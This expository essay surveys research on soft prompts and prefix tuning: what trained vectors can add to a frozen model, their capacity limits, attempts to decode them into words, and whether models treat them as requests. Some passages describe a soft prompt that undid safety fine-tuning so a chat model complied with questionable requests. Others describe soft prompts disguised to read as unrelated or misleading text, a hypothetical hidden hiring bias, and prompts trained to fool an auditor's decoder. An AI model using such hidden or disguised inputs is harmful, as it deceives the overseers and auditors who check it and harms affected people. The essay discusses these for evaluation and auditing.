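Petrov and colleagues, who proved a limit on how a prefix can change attention within a layer, also tested what a model can learn through a prefix. They trained small transformers on lists of ten digits, then froze the weights and trained a prefix for a different task.

One model learned to sort digits in ascending order, and a prefix could not make it sort them in descending order at all. Another model learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. The input did not indicate which task to do, so the model divided its predictions among the four. A prefix of a single position was enough to make it do any one of them.

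The researchers then took a larger model trained on the same four tasks and gave it two new ones. The first was to sort the digits in ascending order and add one to each. The second was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs in the list, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1.

| Task for the frozen model | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sort descending, after training only on ascending | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
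| Do one of the four trained tasks | 90–98% | High (full fine-tuning) |
| Sort ascending and add one | 93% | Not reported |
| Count occurrences | 1% | 92% (LoRA, in a smaller model) |

The 93% result fits the recipe. The model could already sort and add one, and with the prefix it did both together. Counting required something other than these two skills, and the prefix failed at it. The LoRA update had exactly as many trainable numbers as a prefix of length 12, which scored 0% in the same smaller model, so a lack of trainable numbers doesn't explain the failure.

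Petrov and colleagues suggest that the model works on all four tasks in parallel and puts the results in different parts of its internal vectors, and that a later step chooses among them. When they plotted the vectors at the point where the answer begins, each prefix had shifted them into its own cluster. This shift apparently leads the later step to choose that prefix's task. The prefix thus acts much like a switch, but a written request might work through a similar shift, so we can't tell from this whether the model understands anything.

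They attribute the failures to the limit on attention. The sorting model attends to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't reverse that order within its single layer. This explains the sorting result well but the counting result less well, because the LoRA update that succeeded at counting changed only the feed-forward layers, which doesn't alter the attention rule within a layer either. The update must have worked through its effects on later layers, but prefixes affect later layers too. The difference may be that the update processes each digit's own vector, while a prefix mostly adds the same shift everywhere.

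A large language model has learned far more skills than these toy models, so a prefix has far more to select from and combine. Petrov and colleagues also point out that the failures are useful in practice, because if prefix tuning can't get a model to do a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires.

### Soft prompts in untrained networks

Trained vectors can do more than select abilities a network learned in training, because they also work on a network that has had none. Genewein and colleagues froze the coin-flipping transformer at its random starting weights and trained a soft prompt of six vectors. With this prompt, the network came close to the ideal predictor, both for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias.

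Nobody had trained the network to predict anything, yet with six vectors in front it could estimate a coin's bias from the flips. This is hard to explain if the vectors only select an ability the network already has. Predictions worsened quickly beyond 50 flips, the length used in tuning, and LoRA did better. The result also depended on the network's design. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, which has no attention, even though the two kinds of network behaved alike once trained.

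Genewein and colleagues conclude that fairly complex procedures are "easily available in the untrained net". In one sense this must be true, since the weights didn't change. But by that standard, a frozen network already has every ability it can be made to show, and the claim that vectors only select abilities is true by definition. A baby can learn Finnish, but we don't say the baby can already speak it. Similarly, the untrained transformer had the capacity to predict coin flips but acquired the ability only when somebody trained the vectors.

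In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) study a transformer with a single attention layer and random weights. They prove that, for almost any such weights, every function that doesn't change too abruptly has a soft prompt that makes the transformer approximate it. They calculate the prompt from examples of the function, using one vector for each example, instead of training it.

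The method works because attention is already a way of taking weighted averages. Suppose we know a function's value $y_i$ at several points $x_i$ and want to estimate it at a new point $x$. A standard statistical method averages the known values and gives nearby points more weight:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\big)\,y_i}{\sum_i \exp\!\big(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\big)}$$

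Here $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the function is 10 at point 0 and 20 at point 1, and $h$ is 0.5, the weights at point 0.25 are about 0.88 and 0.32, so the estimate is 12.7. This calculation has the same form as attention, with the known points as keys and the function's values at those points as values. Hsu and Lai solve a set of equations to find vectors that the random weights will turn into the right keys and values.

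In this construction, the vectors store the function's values, and the network only interpolates between them. The vectors therefore add an ability rather than call up one the network already had.

The table can get very long. For well-behaved functions, the error bound shrinks as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of vectors and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the input can vary. Halving the bound takes about three times as many vectors with one dimension and 64 times as many with ten.

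Petrov, Torr and Bibi proved earlier, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that a prefix on one attention head can approximate any continuous function of an input vector of fixed length. This is compatible with their finding that prefixes can't teach a model to sort backwards because, despite the title, the proof uses weights chosen for the purpose rather than trained. With those weights, the prefix can store the function without changing how the words of the text attend to one another.

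The bound on prefix length also makes the result hard to use. In the smallest case the theorem covers, the bound grows as $\epsilon^{-378}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by more than $10^{113}$. Shorter prefixes may well be enough, since this is only an upper bound, but the proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find them in a real model.

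Universality doesn't set trained vectors apart from ordinary text, either. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one suitably built transformer of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt, which acts as a program. If the only question were what some transformer could do with some prompt, written prompts would be as capable of adding abilities as trained vectors.

More realistic limits on length restrict what written prompts can do. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that no transformer with fixed weights can solve every task using written prompts whose length is at most a polynomial in the length of the answers. They also prove that finding the best such prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The first limit does not apply to soft prompts in certain specially built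 models, where they can memorise any finite set of answers.

### How much the vectors can hold

The universal constructions show what a prompt can do when someone designs the weights to suit it or makes the prompt as long as necessary. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, instead ask what a prompt can do in any given transformer. They measure this by how many arbitrary question-answer pairs the prompt can make the model reproduce.

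The proof works by counting prompts. A transformer's output changes smoothly with its input, so two prompts that are close enough produce almost the same answers, and only a limited number of prompts differ enough to matter. Suppose each vector has 1,000 usefully different settings and each question has ten possible answers. Five vectors then give $1000^5=10^{15}$ different prompts, while a list of $k$ questions has $10^k$ possible sets of answers. With more than 15 questions, there are more sets of answers than prompts, and most sets have no prompt that produces them. Ten vectors would raise the limit to 30 questions.

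Meyer and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of pairs can grow no faster than the length of the prompt. They also prove that there is a ceiling no prompt can exceed, however long it is. The actual figures depend on the model and how accurate the answers have to be.

These results explain why the universal constructions require such long prompts. Meyer and colleagues calculate that one of them would need a prompt longer than $10^{10^{640}}$ to memorise two short pairs.

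The limits show that vectors can't make a given model do everything, but they don't show that vectors only call up abilities the model already has. A soft prompt that holds 15 arbitrary answers has added 15 facts, which the model may have had no way of producing before. The limits also don't distinguish vectors from weights. A LoRA update with limited range and precision also has a limited number of usefully different settings, so a similar count would apply.

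These limits hardly matter for the developer who wants short answers, because brevity takes little information to specify and her model has already written many short answers. The question is harder when somebody wants the vectors to improve a model's performance on a difficult task.

### Training a prefix to reason

Gupta and colleagues argue that written examples mostly steer a model, while a trained prefix can teach it to reason. For their hardest tests, they used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained a prefix on worked solutions from the public OpenThoughts-3 collection and, for comparison, trained the same model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

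On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the model with the prefix answered 83 correctly (41.92%), more than the models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a small lead could be luck. The model with the prefix also wrote 34% less than the fully fine-tuned one before reaching an answer.

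On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the prefix left the model's score unchanged at about 13%. Training the weights lowered it to about 10%, or roughly two fewer correct answers over the two years' papers. Gupta and colleagues suspect their training data, which included only solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. They also stopped the model at that length during the test, and competition problems often need longer reasoning.

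The gain on GPQA seems to come from better use of old skills rather than from a new one. The questions depend heavily on scientific knowledge, and most of that knowledge must have come from the frozen weights. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the prefix encodes guidance about the task, which lets the model get to the answer more directly. If a student does better in an exam after being told to stop rambling and check each option, we don't usually say she has learned more physics. The AIME result fits this reading, but it is weak evidence, because training the weights didn't help there either.

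The results on easier mathematics are better evidence for a new skill. Gupta and colleagues trained a prefix for Llama 2, an older Meta model, and tested it on the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. The model scored 44.8 percentage points higher with the prefix than with the best prompt made of written examples. The prefix also needed 59% less training data than LoRA to reach 50% accuracy. If the model already had the ability, we might expect written examples to have brought out more of it.

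But written examples may be a poor way to bring out the ability. The coin experiment showed the same pattern on a small scale. Six vectors did what no six tokens could, though a longer sequence of tokens could also produce the behaviour. If the original Llama 2 often solved these problems when given several hundred attempts at each, that would suggest the prefix makes the model do reliably what it could already do sometimes.

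Gupta and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to think that prefixes add something. Attention outputs a mixture of value vectors, so its output always lies in their span. A LoRA update changes the values by acting on the text's own vectors. If the text supplies $t$ independent directions and the update has rank $r$, the update can add at most $\min(t,r)$ new directions. A prefix of length $m$ can add up to $m$, regardless of the text. For example, if the text's vectors all lie on one line, LoRA can add only one new direction, while a prefix of length two can add two.

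In their trained models, about 70–90% of the prefix's strength lay outside the directions that the original model mainly used. This shows that the prefixes did something unusual inside the network, but not that they added a skill, since vectors of random numbers would also point in new directions. The frozen layers above still have to turn the prefix into something useful, so its effect depends on how those layers respond.

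The comparison also favours the prefix in one respect. Gupta and colleagues applied LoRA only to the key and value matrices, and their theorem covers only the values in a single attention layer. Many developers also apply LoRA to the feed-forward layers, where Petrov and colleagues used it to teach a model to count. However, the prefix also beat full fine-tuning, which had no such restriction, on GPQA.

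On this evidence, a prefix can get a large model to do things that no reasonable written prompt has. Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on how finely we divide skills. Solving a word problem takes reading, arithmetic and a sense of what to do next, and Llama 2 could do some of each. A prefix that made it combine them reliably would have taught it something in the way a good recipe teaches a cook.

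### Soft prompts as a measure of capability

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes that evaluators use the number of vectors a soft prompt needs as a measure of how close the model already is to having an ability, rather than ask whether the prompt selects the ability or adds it. This could be useful for testing dangerous capabilities, because gradient descent searches much more thoroughly than a person writing prompts. If a tester can't find a written prompt that makes a model do something harmful, the model may be unable to do it, or the tester may not have found the right words.

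Nordby calls the measure conditional distance. For a model $M$, a set of task examples $D$ and a target loss $T$, it is the smallest number of vectors that gets the loss down to the target:

$$C(M,D,T)=\min\{\,n : L(M,D,n)\le T\,\}$$

The more vectors it takes to produce a behaviour, the less accessible it is, from easily accessible at one vector to distant at hundreds. When there is no natural target, Nordby looks for the point where adding vectors stops helping. He prefers soft prompts to LoRA and prefix tuning, which reach further into the network and so may introduce abilities it didn't have.

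Nordby tried the idea on small open models. A model with 410 million parameters had to repeat a one-token string indefinitely, and its loss fell from 19.8 to 0.16 with one vector and to almost zero with four. On chess, a model with 160 million parameters kept improving up to 1,024 vectors, and even then it struggled to produce legal moves. As a check, he also trained soft prompts for the models' original task of predicting ordinary text. These brought no real improvement, as one would expect if the models were already predicting it as well as they could.

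Another test concerned behaviour that training had suppressed. The fine-tuned chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, is slightly worse than the original at predicting ordinary web text. A soft prompt of 64 vectors lowered its loss from 2.334 to 2.294, close to the 2.285 that the original model reached with its own soft prompt. The prompted chat model was also more likely to comply with questionable requests. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model capable of much of its original behaviour, and changing the input was enough to bring it back.

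Nordby had limited computing power and often stopped training before it had finished. In a pathfinding task, 64 vectors did worse than 16. A longer prompt should be able to do at least as well as a shorter one, so this result can't be a real feature of the model. A high distance may therefore mean only that the optimiser failed.

The number of vectors needed depends not only on how accessible an ability is but also on how much the prompt has to specify. Repeating the nine-token string "the great and terrible meowster jones" took many more vectors than repeating a single token. The vectors have to specify which string to repeat, and a longer string contains more information, so the difference presumably doesn't mean the model is worse at repeating long strings. A chess prompt with 1,024 vectors contains about 786,000 numbers, enough to hold a good deal of information about chess itself.

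The untrained transformer needed only six vectors to predict coin flips, so a model can need few vectors even for an ability that nobody trained into it. Evaluators could run the same test on a copy of the model with random weights. The ability probably owes something to the model's training if the random copy needs far more vectors or never succeeds. If it needs about the same number, most of the ability comes from the vectors.

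## Whether people can read what a soft prompt says

The number of vectors a behaviour needs roughly indicates how much information they hold, but not what that information is. Someone can state the content of an instruction in a sentence, such as "answers should be short". If the developer's four vectors are also an instruction, another person should be able to work out what request they encode, at least in principle.

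### The nearest words

The simplest way to try to read a soft prompt is to look up the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to each vector. Lester and colleagues did this with their soft prompts for T5 and found that the five tokens nearest to a vector tended to have related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", while random vectors produced no such groups. The names of the possible answers also turned up among the nearest tokens, even when training started from random numbers. Prompts for BoolQ, where about a fifth of the questions concern nature or science, often had "science" and "technology" nearby.

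The words made no sense when read in sequence, though. Patel and colleagues print several 100-vector prompts that they trained on BoolQ with the smallest T5 model. They are a jumble of Romanian words, fragments and punctuation, with "yes" repeated many times. The best of their soft prompts scored 62%, against 38% with no prompt. The two scores add up to 100%, so the training may simply have turned a model that always answered "no" into one that always answered "yes". If so, the repeated "yes" was a good clue to what the prompt did, but it wasn't really a request.

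The developer would get even less help. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes almost exactly her case, a soft prompt of four vectors trained to reproduce the effect of "Be concise" on Gemma 3 4B. The soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model's probabilities with and without the written words. The nearest tokens were "London" and three words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean, meaning roughly "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". Even these were not close to the trained vectors. Each had a cosine similarity of about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

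*Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, 2023) reported that soft prompts typically occupy regions of the embedding space away from natural language. Comparing them directly with words may therefore be misleading.

### Prompts that read as something else

Even when a soft prompt lies close to real words, those words can be misleading about what it does. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) proposed that for any text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest words are that text and which does a chosen task almost as well as the best soft prompt. The text can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it.

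To find such prompts, they added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\ell'(P)=\ell(P)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert P-E(t)\rVert^2}{L}$$

Here $\ell(P)$ is the loss on the task, $E(t)$ contains the embeddings of the target text $t$, and $L$ is the length of $t$ in tokens. The added term grows as the prompt vectors move away from these embeddings, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the term's weight. Training also started from these embeddings.

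Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks: two on the sentiment of film reviews and one each on news topics, telling opinion from fact, and the type of answer a question calls for. They chose 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection.

Averaged over the tasks, the nearest words overlapped with the target text by about 94%, which usually meant one wrong word, and accuracy was less than 2% lower than with ordinary soft prompts of the same length. The words nearest to one prompt formed a line of C++ code that keeps a number within limits. That prompt sorted film reviews into five grades with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as ordinary soft prompts. The words nearest to another formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and that prompt sorted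 news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy.

This is possible because many different vectors share the same nearest word. Suppose, in one dimension, that three words have embeddings at 2, 3 and 4. Vectors at 2.6 and 3.4 then both read as the middle word. Reading them this way discards the difference between them, but the network receives the exact numbers, and its many layers can turn small differences at the input into large ones at the output. Accuracy on one of the film-review tasks fell by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest, which fits this explanation. Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

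Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts to read as correct descriptions of their tasks. These did no better than prompts that read as irrelevant text; both had an average loss of about 1.5%. They take this as further evidence that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". That claim is stronger than the result supports. Li and Liang found that GPT-2 is poor at following written instructions, so a prompt gains little from staying near the embeddings of an instruction.

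The experiment refutes the idea that the nearest words reliably reveal what a soft prompt does. It leaves open whether the vectors have content that another method could recover. The prompt that read as C++ still contained whatever the model needed to grade film reviews, in the differences between its vectors and the embeddings of those words. The researchers also pushed these prompts towards the chosen texts on purpose, so we can't tell how often ordinary training produces a misleading reading. Their results also contain traces of the task. One target sentence ended in "passive sheep", but in some prompts trained on film reviews the ending became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five grades.

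### Training prompts to be readable

A developer could instead require the prompt to be readable from the start. Patel and colleagues say such a prompt must be faithful, meaning that its nearest words have much the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand those words. They measured scrutability by perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well.

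Search methods that use only real tokens are automatically faithful, but one of them, PEZ, did no better than using no prompt. With RLPrompt, rewarding low perplexity lowered accuracy on film reviews and still didn't produce a request to judge them. One longer prompt was "Site" three times, then "Manager" many times, then "State" several times. Repetition is very predictable, so it lowered perplexity without making the prompt meaningful. The results were a little better when the task was to rewrite reviews in another style. Odd fragments such as "Ggrated" gave way to words like "description", but the rewritten text scored about 10% lower on preserving content.

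Patel and colleagues suggest that perplexity may be a poor measure, or that soft prompts can't be "meaningfully interpreted in the framing of a prompt". Their experiments support the first explanation more than the second. The prompts from RLPrompt were ordinary tokens, so they provide little evidence about what trained vectors contain. DistilGPT2, the model that received them, also had no instruction tuning, so there is little reason to expect a search for prompts that work on it to find a clear request.

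### Mixtures of words

Since one word per vector loses too much, Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, express each vector as a weighted mixture of many words:

$$p\approx\sum_w r_w e_w$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$ and $r_w$ is its weight. They applied this to P-tuning on BERT, with three trained vectors.

Replacing the trained vectors with their nearest words lowered accuracy to about 50% on all four tasks, which is no better than guessing on the three tasks with two possible answers. The mixtures preserved much more of the accuracy, scoring between 67% and 75%, compared with 72% to 86% for the original vectors.

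But different mixtures of words can produce the same vector. If three words have the embeddings (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the vector (2,2) is two parts of the third word, or two parts of each of the others. BERT has 30,522 tokens and only 768 numbers in each vector, so there are normally infinitely many possible mixtures. Ju and colleagues therefore limited the choice to 1,500 words common in the task's data and favoured words that affected the model's answers much as the trained vectors did. They checked the method on the embeddings of real words, where they knew the right answer. Given the embedding of "what", it put 41% of the weight on that word in one test. For "exactly", it mostly found synonyms like "completely". For "cat", which had nothing to do with the task, it put 1.3% of the weight on the right word.

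The mixtures still helped reveal a weakness that ordinary test scores did not show. Those for film reviews gave weight to words like "taste" and "quality", which suggested that the prompt made BERT respond to anything good or bad, whether or not it concerned the film. Ju and colleagues tested this by adding "The food tastes delicious." to negative reviews and "The food tastes unpalatable." to positive ones. Accuracy fell from 87% to 2.5% for the vectors trained on the most data. A written prompt might have failed in the same way, so the fault may lie partly with BERT.

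### Descriptions from inside the model

The model can process a soft prompt, so it may be a better decoder than a table of embeddings. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025) use it this way in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, with a method they call InSPEcT. They run the soft prompt through the model and save the vectors it produces at some layer. Then they give the model a text that lists a few other tasks, such as identifying an author or sorting customer feedback, and ends in a row of placeholders. At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholders' vectors with the saved ones and let the model continue the text. If the saved vectors represent a task, the continuation should describe it.

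With Meta's Llama models, this often worked. A prompt trained on film reviews produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Descriptions generally improved as a soft prompt got better at its task, and longer prompts were easier to describe. Ramati and colleagues also got relevant descriptions when they left out the example tasks, so the content can't all have come from the examples.

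The descriptions sometimes revealed faults in the soft prompts. For some prompts that sorted film reviews into five grades, the descriptions listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and the model using those prompts often confused "good" with "great" and "bad" with "terrible". In another test, the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a dataset in which certain words happen to go with certain answers. The model tended to choose the associated answer too often when such a word appeared in the description, but showed no such bias on average when none did.

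An accurate description was not always a good substitute for the vectors, however:

| Description used as a written prompt | Accuracy with the soft prompt | Accuracy with the description |
|---|---|---|
| "World, Technology, Sports, Business, Entertainment" | 95% | 8.4% |
| "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive, negative, or neutral" | 90% | 75% |
| A definition of "subjective" | 96% | 62% |

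The list of news topics did worst, presumably because it names a subject, which is something like the content of an instruction, but doesn't ask for anything. Ramati and colleagues say they want information about the prompt rather than a replacement for it, so these scores are not a failure by their own standard.

InSPEcT is harder to use without knowing the task in advance. A model with 32 layers offers 1,024 combinations of the layer to copy from and the layer to copy into. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most of these combinations produce nonsense. Researchers who know the task can pick the combination whose output best matches it, but someone who doesn't know the task can't choose this way.

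Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to describe soft prompts in words. They made thousands of soft prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each made up of 20 vectors and trained on its own dataset, and paired each one with a description of its task. Then they used LoRA to train a copy of the same model to write the description when given the vectors.

One version of the translator had to name the five categories that a soft prompt sorts sentences into. On new prompts, it named 80% of them correctly. It correctly listed "compassion, sorrow, mercy, pity, empathy" for a prompt that was only 41% accurate, so a description of a task can be recovered from a soft prompt even when the model does that task badly. Another version handled many kinds of tasks, including summarising and writing questions. Some of its descriptions were nearly perfect, but others were fluent and wrong. For example,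 it described a prompt for grading film reviews on a five-point scale as one for sorting sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and information.

Kongsomjit and colleagues then used the descriptions as written prompts on 96 new tasks and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with ROUGE-L. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7. The translations averaged 0.22, roughly 32% of the soft prompts' score, while descriptions from InSPEcT reached 13% of it. The 0.22 came from generating several translations of each prompt and keeping whichever worked best on the task's training examples. Without that selection, the translator scored 0.18.

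### Where the missing performance goes

The lost 68% could mean that the translator is poor, or that part of what the vectors do has no equivalent in words. In the same experiments, the correct task description, written by people, scored only 0.24 on the tasks used to train the translator, and a paraphrase of it scored 0.27. On the new tasks, the translations also came close to the correct descriptions. So even a perfect translator of this kind would hardly have closed the gap with the soft prompts, because most of the loss occurs between a short description of a task and the vectors trained on it.

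The rest may still be expressible in words. Each soft prompt was trained on 450 examples, which show the exact form the answers should take. If the model writes "The explanation is plausible" when the expected answer is "plausible", it is right, but the usual ROUGE-L formula gives it 0.4 instead of 1. A longer written prompt could explain the format, the borderline cases and any quirks in how people labelled the data. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns to state the task but not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it, because their descriptions don't cover that. Researchers could test how much can't be put into words by giving the model the fullest written prompt they can devise, including worked examples, and measuring the gap that remains.

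There is some evidence that trained vectors can hold information that words capture badly. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studies models that process both images and text. When the request omitted an object's name, the trained vectors compensated for the missing name, and they were closer to the model's vectors for pieces of pictures of that object than to those for any relevant word. A person could still say which object it was, but the name leaves out the details of how the object looks.

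The soft prompt trained to imitate "Be concise" has an almost exact equivalent in words, yet its nearest words are gibberish. So a decoder's failure is weak evidence that there is nothing to read. A description can also be correct without working as a prompt. In the coin experiment, "this coin lands heads a fifth of the time" fully states what the six vectors were trained to convey, but the network could not use the sentence because its vocabulary contains only heads and tails.

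If the decoders are mainly at fault, the vectors might be an instruction in a form that people can't yet read. If some of the vectors' effect can't be put into words, that part lacks one of the usual marks of an instruction, although a dance teacher's "Do it like this" lacks it too. Being able to read the vectors wouldn't show that they are an instruction. "Keeps the room at 20 degrees" accurately describes a thermostat's setting, but the thermostat hasn't understood a request. Kongsomjit and colleagues speculate that a similar translator could describe LoRA updates. If it can, the fact that trained vectors can be described in words will no longer help to distinguish them from changes to the weights.

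### Checking a soft prompt from someone else

These limits matter when a company uses a soft prompt that it didn't train. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a supplier whose soft prompt ranks job applicants. The words nearest to the prompt describe a fair assessment of qualifications, but the prompt marks down applicants from a minority group. The customer reads the words, tries a few applications and doesn't notice the bias. Bailey and colleagues also warn that unreadable prompts could let someone manipulate a deployed model.

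A supplier may have an innocent reason to make a prompt unreadable. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) uses soft prompts to hide the text of a company's standing instructions while keeping their function, which could protect the instructions from being copied. So an auditor can't treat unreadability as a sign of bad intent.

The newer decoders give the auditor a starting point. InSPEcT found biases that the researchers had not put there deliberately, although they knew which words to look for. But a correct description, such as "Rank these applicants by qualifications", might cover most of what the supplier's prompt does and leave out the harmful part. A dishonest supplier could probably also train a prompt to mislead a particular decoder by adding a term to the loss, as Khashabi and colleagues did for nearest words. Nobody seems to have tested the translator against this.

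Better decoders would help a lot if the problem is mainly translation. If part of the soft prompt's effect can't be put into words, even an accurate and complete translation would leave that part unchecked. In either case, the auditor has to test what the model does, for instance with pairs of applications that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's background. Because the model is frozen, she can run each pair with and without the soft prompt. This would catch a general bias, but it could easily miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. If the prompt were written in words, she might find those circumstances by reading it.

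## Whether the model takes a soft prompt as something said to it

Testing a soft prompt on pairs of job applications shows an auditor what it makes the model do, but not whether the model has taken it as a request, which it must do for the prompt to count as an instruction. Someone who understands a request to be concise can do more than carry it out. He can say what he was asked, combine it with a second request, work out what "don't be concise" would mean, drop it when a later request contradicts it, or refuse. Swapping a cook's salt cellar changes the food but gives the cook none of these options. Researchers can look for each of these abilities in a model, and they have made the most progress with trained vectors that take the place of a single word.

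### A made-up word in an ordinary sentence

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and language models sort the world into different concepts and need new words, or neologisms, to communicate about them. Words are attractive partly because they combine with the rest of the language, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

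The made-up word that Hewitt and colleagues trained for short answers was one of seven. Each word's vector starts as the embedding of a neutral word that Gemma already has, such as "accurate" or "single", and each training question comes with two replies. The preferred reply has the property the word should stand for, and the rejected reply is the model's ordinary one. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector to lower

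$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_c-r_r)\big)-\log\sigma(\beta r_c)$$

Here $r_c$ is how much the log probability of the preferred reply has risen since training began, $r_r$ is the same for the rejected reply, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the loss starts at about 1.39. If $r_c$ rises to 5 and $r_r$ falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44. The first term rewards a widening gap between the two replies, and the second makes sure the preferred reply itself becomes more probable. The words closed 92% of the gap to the target behaviour on average with this contrastive loss, against 70% with an ordinary loss on the preferred replies alone.

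No training example defines the word. Gemma processes only questions, the word and replies, so anything it reports about the word's meaning must come from the vector or from guessing.

| Property trained into the word | Gap closed by the word | Gap closed by a description of it |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% |
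| Flattery | 103% | 100% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 83% |

### Asking the model about the word

To get the descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each made-up word and wrote the first few words of each reply themselves, so that Gemma would answer the question. When they asked what the replies for the wrong-answer word were like, Gemma's continuation began "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". A larger Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then combined the twelve replies for each word into one instruction. Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma this instruction in place of the made-up word to measure how much of the behaviour it restored. On average, the instruction closed 83% of the gap.

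This looks like good evidence that Gemma can report what the word asks for, but the result is partly due to Gemini. The questions contained "Give me a ___ answer", so Gemma's replies displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. The clearest case is the flattery word. When asked what flattery replies were like, Gemma once described them as "almost robotic" and overly formal, and another time as a playful way of avoiding a direct answer. Both descriptions are wrong, but its other replies were full of compliments to the user. Gemini's instruction was to open with a warm compliment, and it closed 100% of the gap. Gemini could have inferred that instruction from Gemma's flattery, as an outside observer could. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the word for using "like".

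A high score also doesn't guarantee that the description is right. The training data for wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but the instruction told Gemma to reply with random words or strings of characters. The score could still exceed 100% because such replies are certainly wrong.

Single synonyms did much worse. The most common synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one 39%. The synonyms often seem to reflect the vector's starting point instead of what it had learned. The word for wrong answers started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro". The word for using "like" also started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

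The oddest synonym, "lack", came from an informal experiment with a word for one-sentence answers. Gemma's output defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed ten synonyms, including "no" and "absence". When Hewitt and colleagues asked for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's replies fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With the same phrase added to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma's reply listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, followed by "Repeat." The phrase also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

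Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that means brevity to the models but not to people. Not every strange word in that position shortens the reply. "Record", another synonym that Gemma offered for one-sentence answers, left the average at 42.8. Gemma made up a history for the learned word, but its substitute "lack" still produced a good part of the same shortening. This is some evidence that Gemma has access to the vector's content, although a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out.

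The length of Gemma's reply in the same exchange seems more telling, though it is only one example. The question mentioned the word without asking for a one-sentence answer, and Gemma replied with a numbered list of ten explained items and an offer of more. So the word did not shorten every reply to a text that contained it. People treat requests this way too, as when a librarian explains at normal volume what "Be quiet" means. A vector that simply made the end of a reply more probable should have shortened the list as well.

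### Combining and negating the words

A word that takes part in language should still work when the sentence around it changes. Hewitt and colleagues tested five of their words in new sentences, comparing words trained only with "Give me a ___ answer" with words trained in a range of phrasings:

| Request | One training phrasing | Many training phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a ___ answer" | 101% | 94% |
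| One word, various phrasings | 75% | 96% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% |
| Two words together | 52% | 76% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% |

The scores for single negated words are 100 minus the usual score. If the whole phrase "not ___" had no effect on Gemma's answers, the score would be 100%. If only "not" had no effect, it would be around zero. With one training phrasing, the 76% score means that 24% of the trained effect remained. Some of the drop from 101% probably happened because the sentence was unfamiliar, since other rephrasings lowered the effect to 75%, but "not" lowered it much further. Gemma was apparently combining an English word it had already learned with a vector that had appeared in only one sentence. The test shows only that Gemma mostly stopped producing the trained property, not that it produced the opposite.

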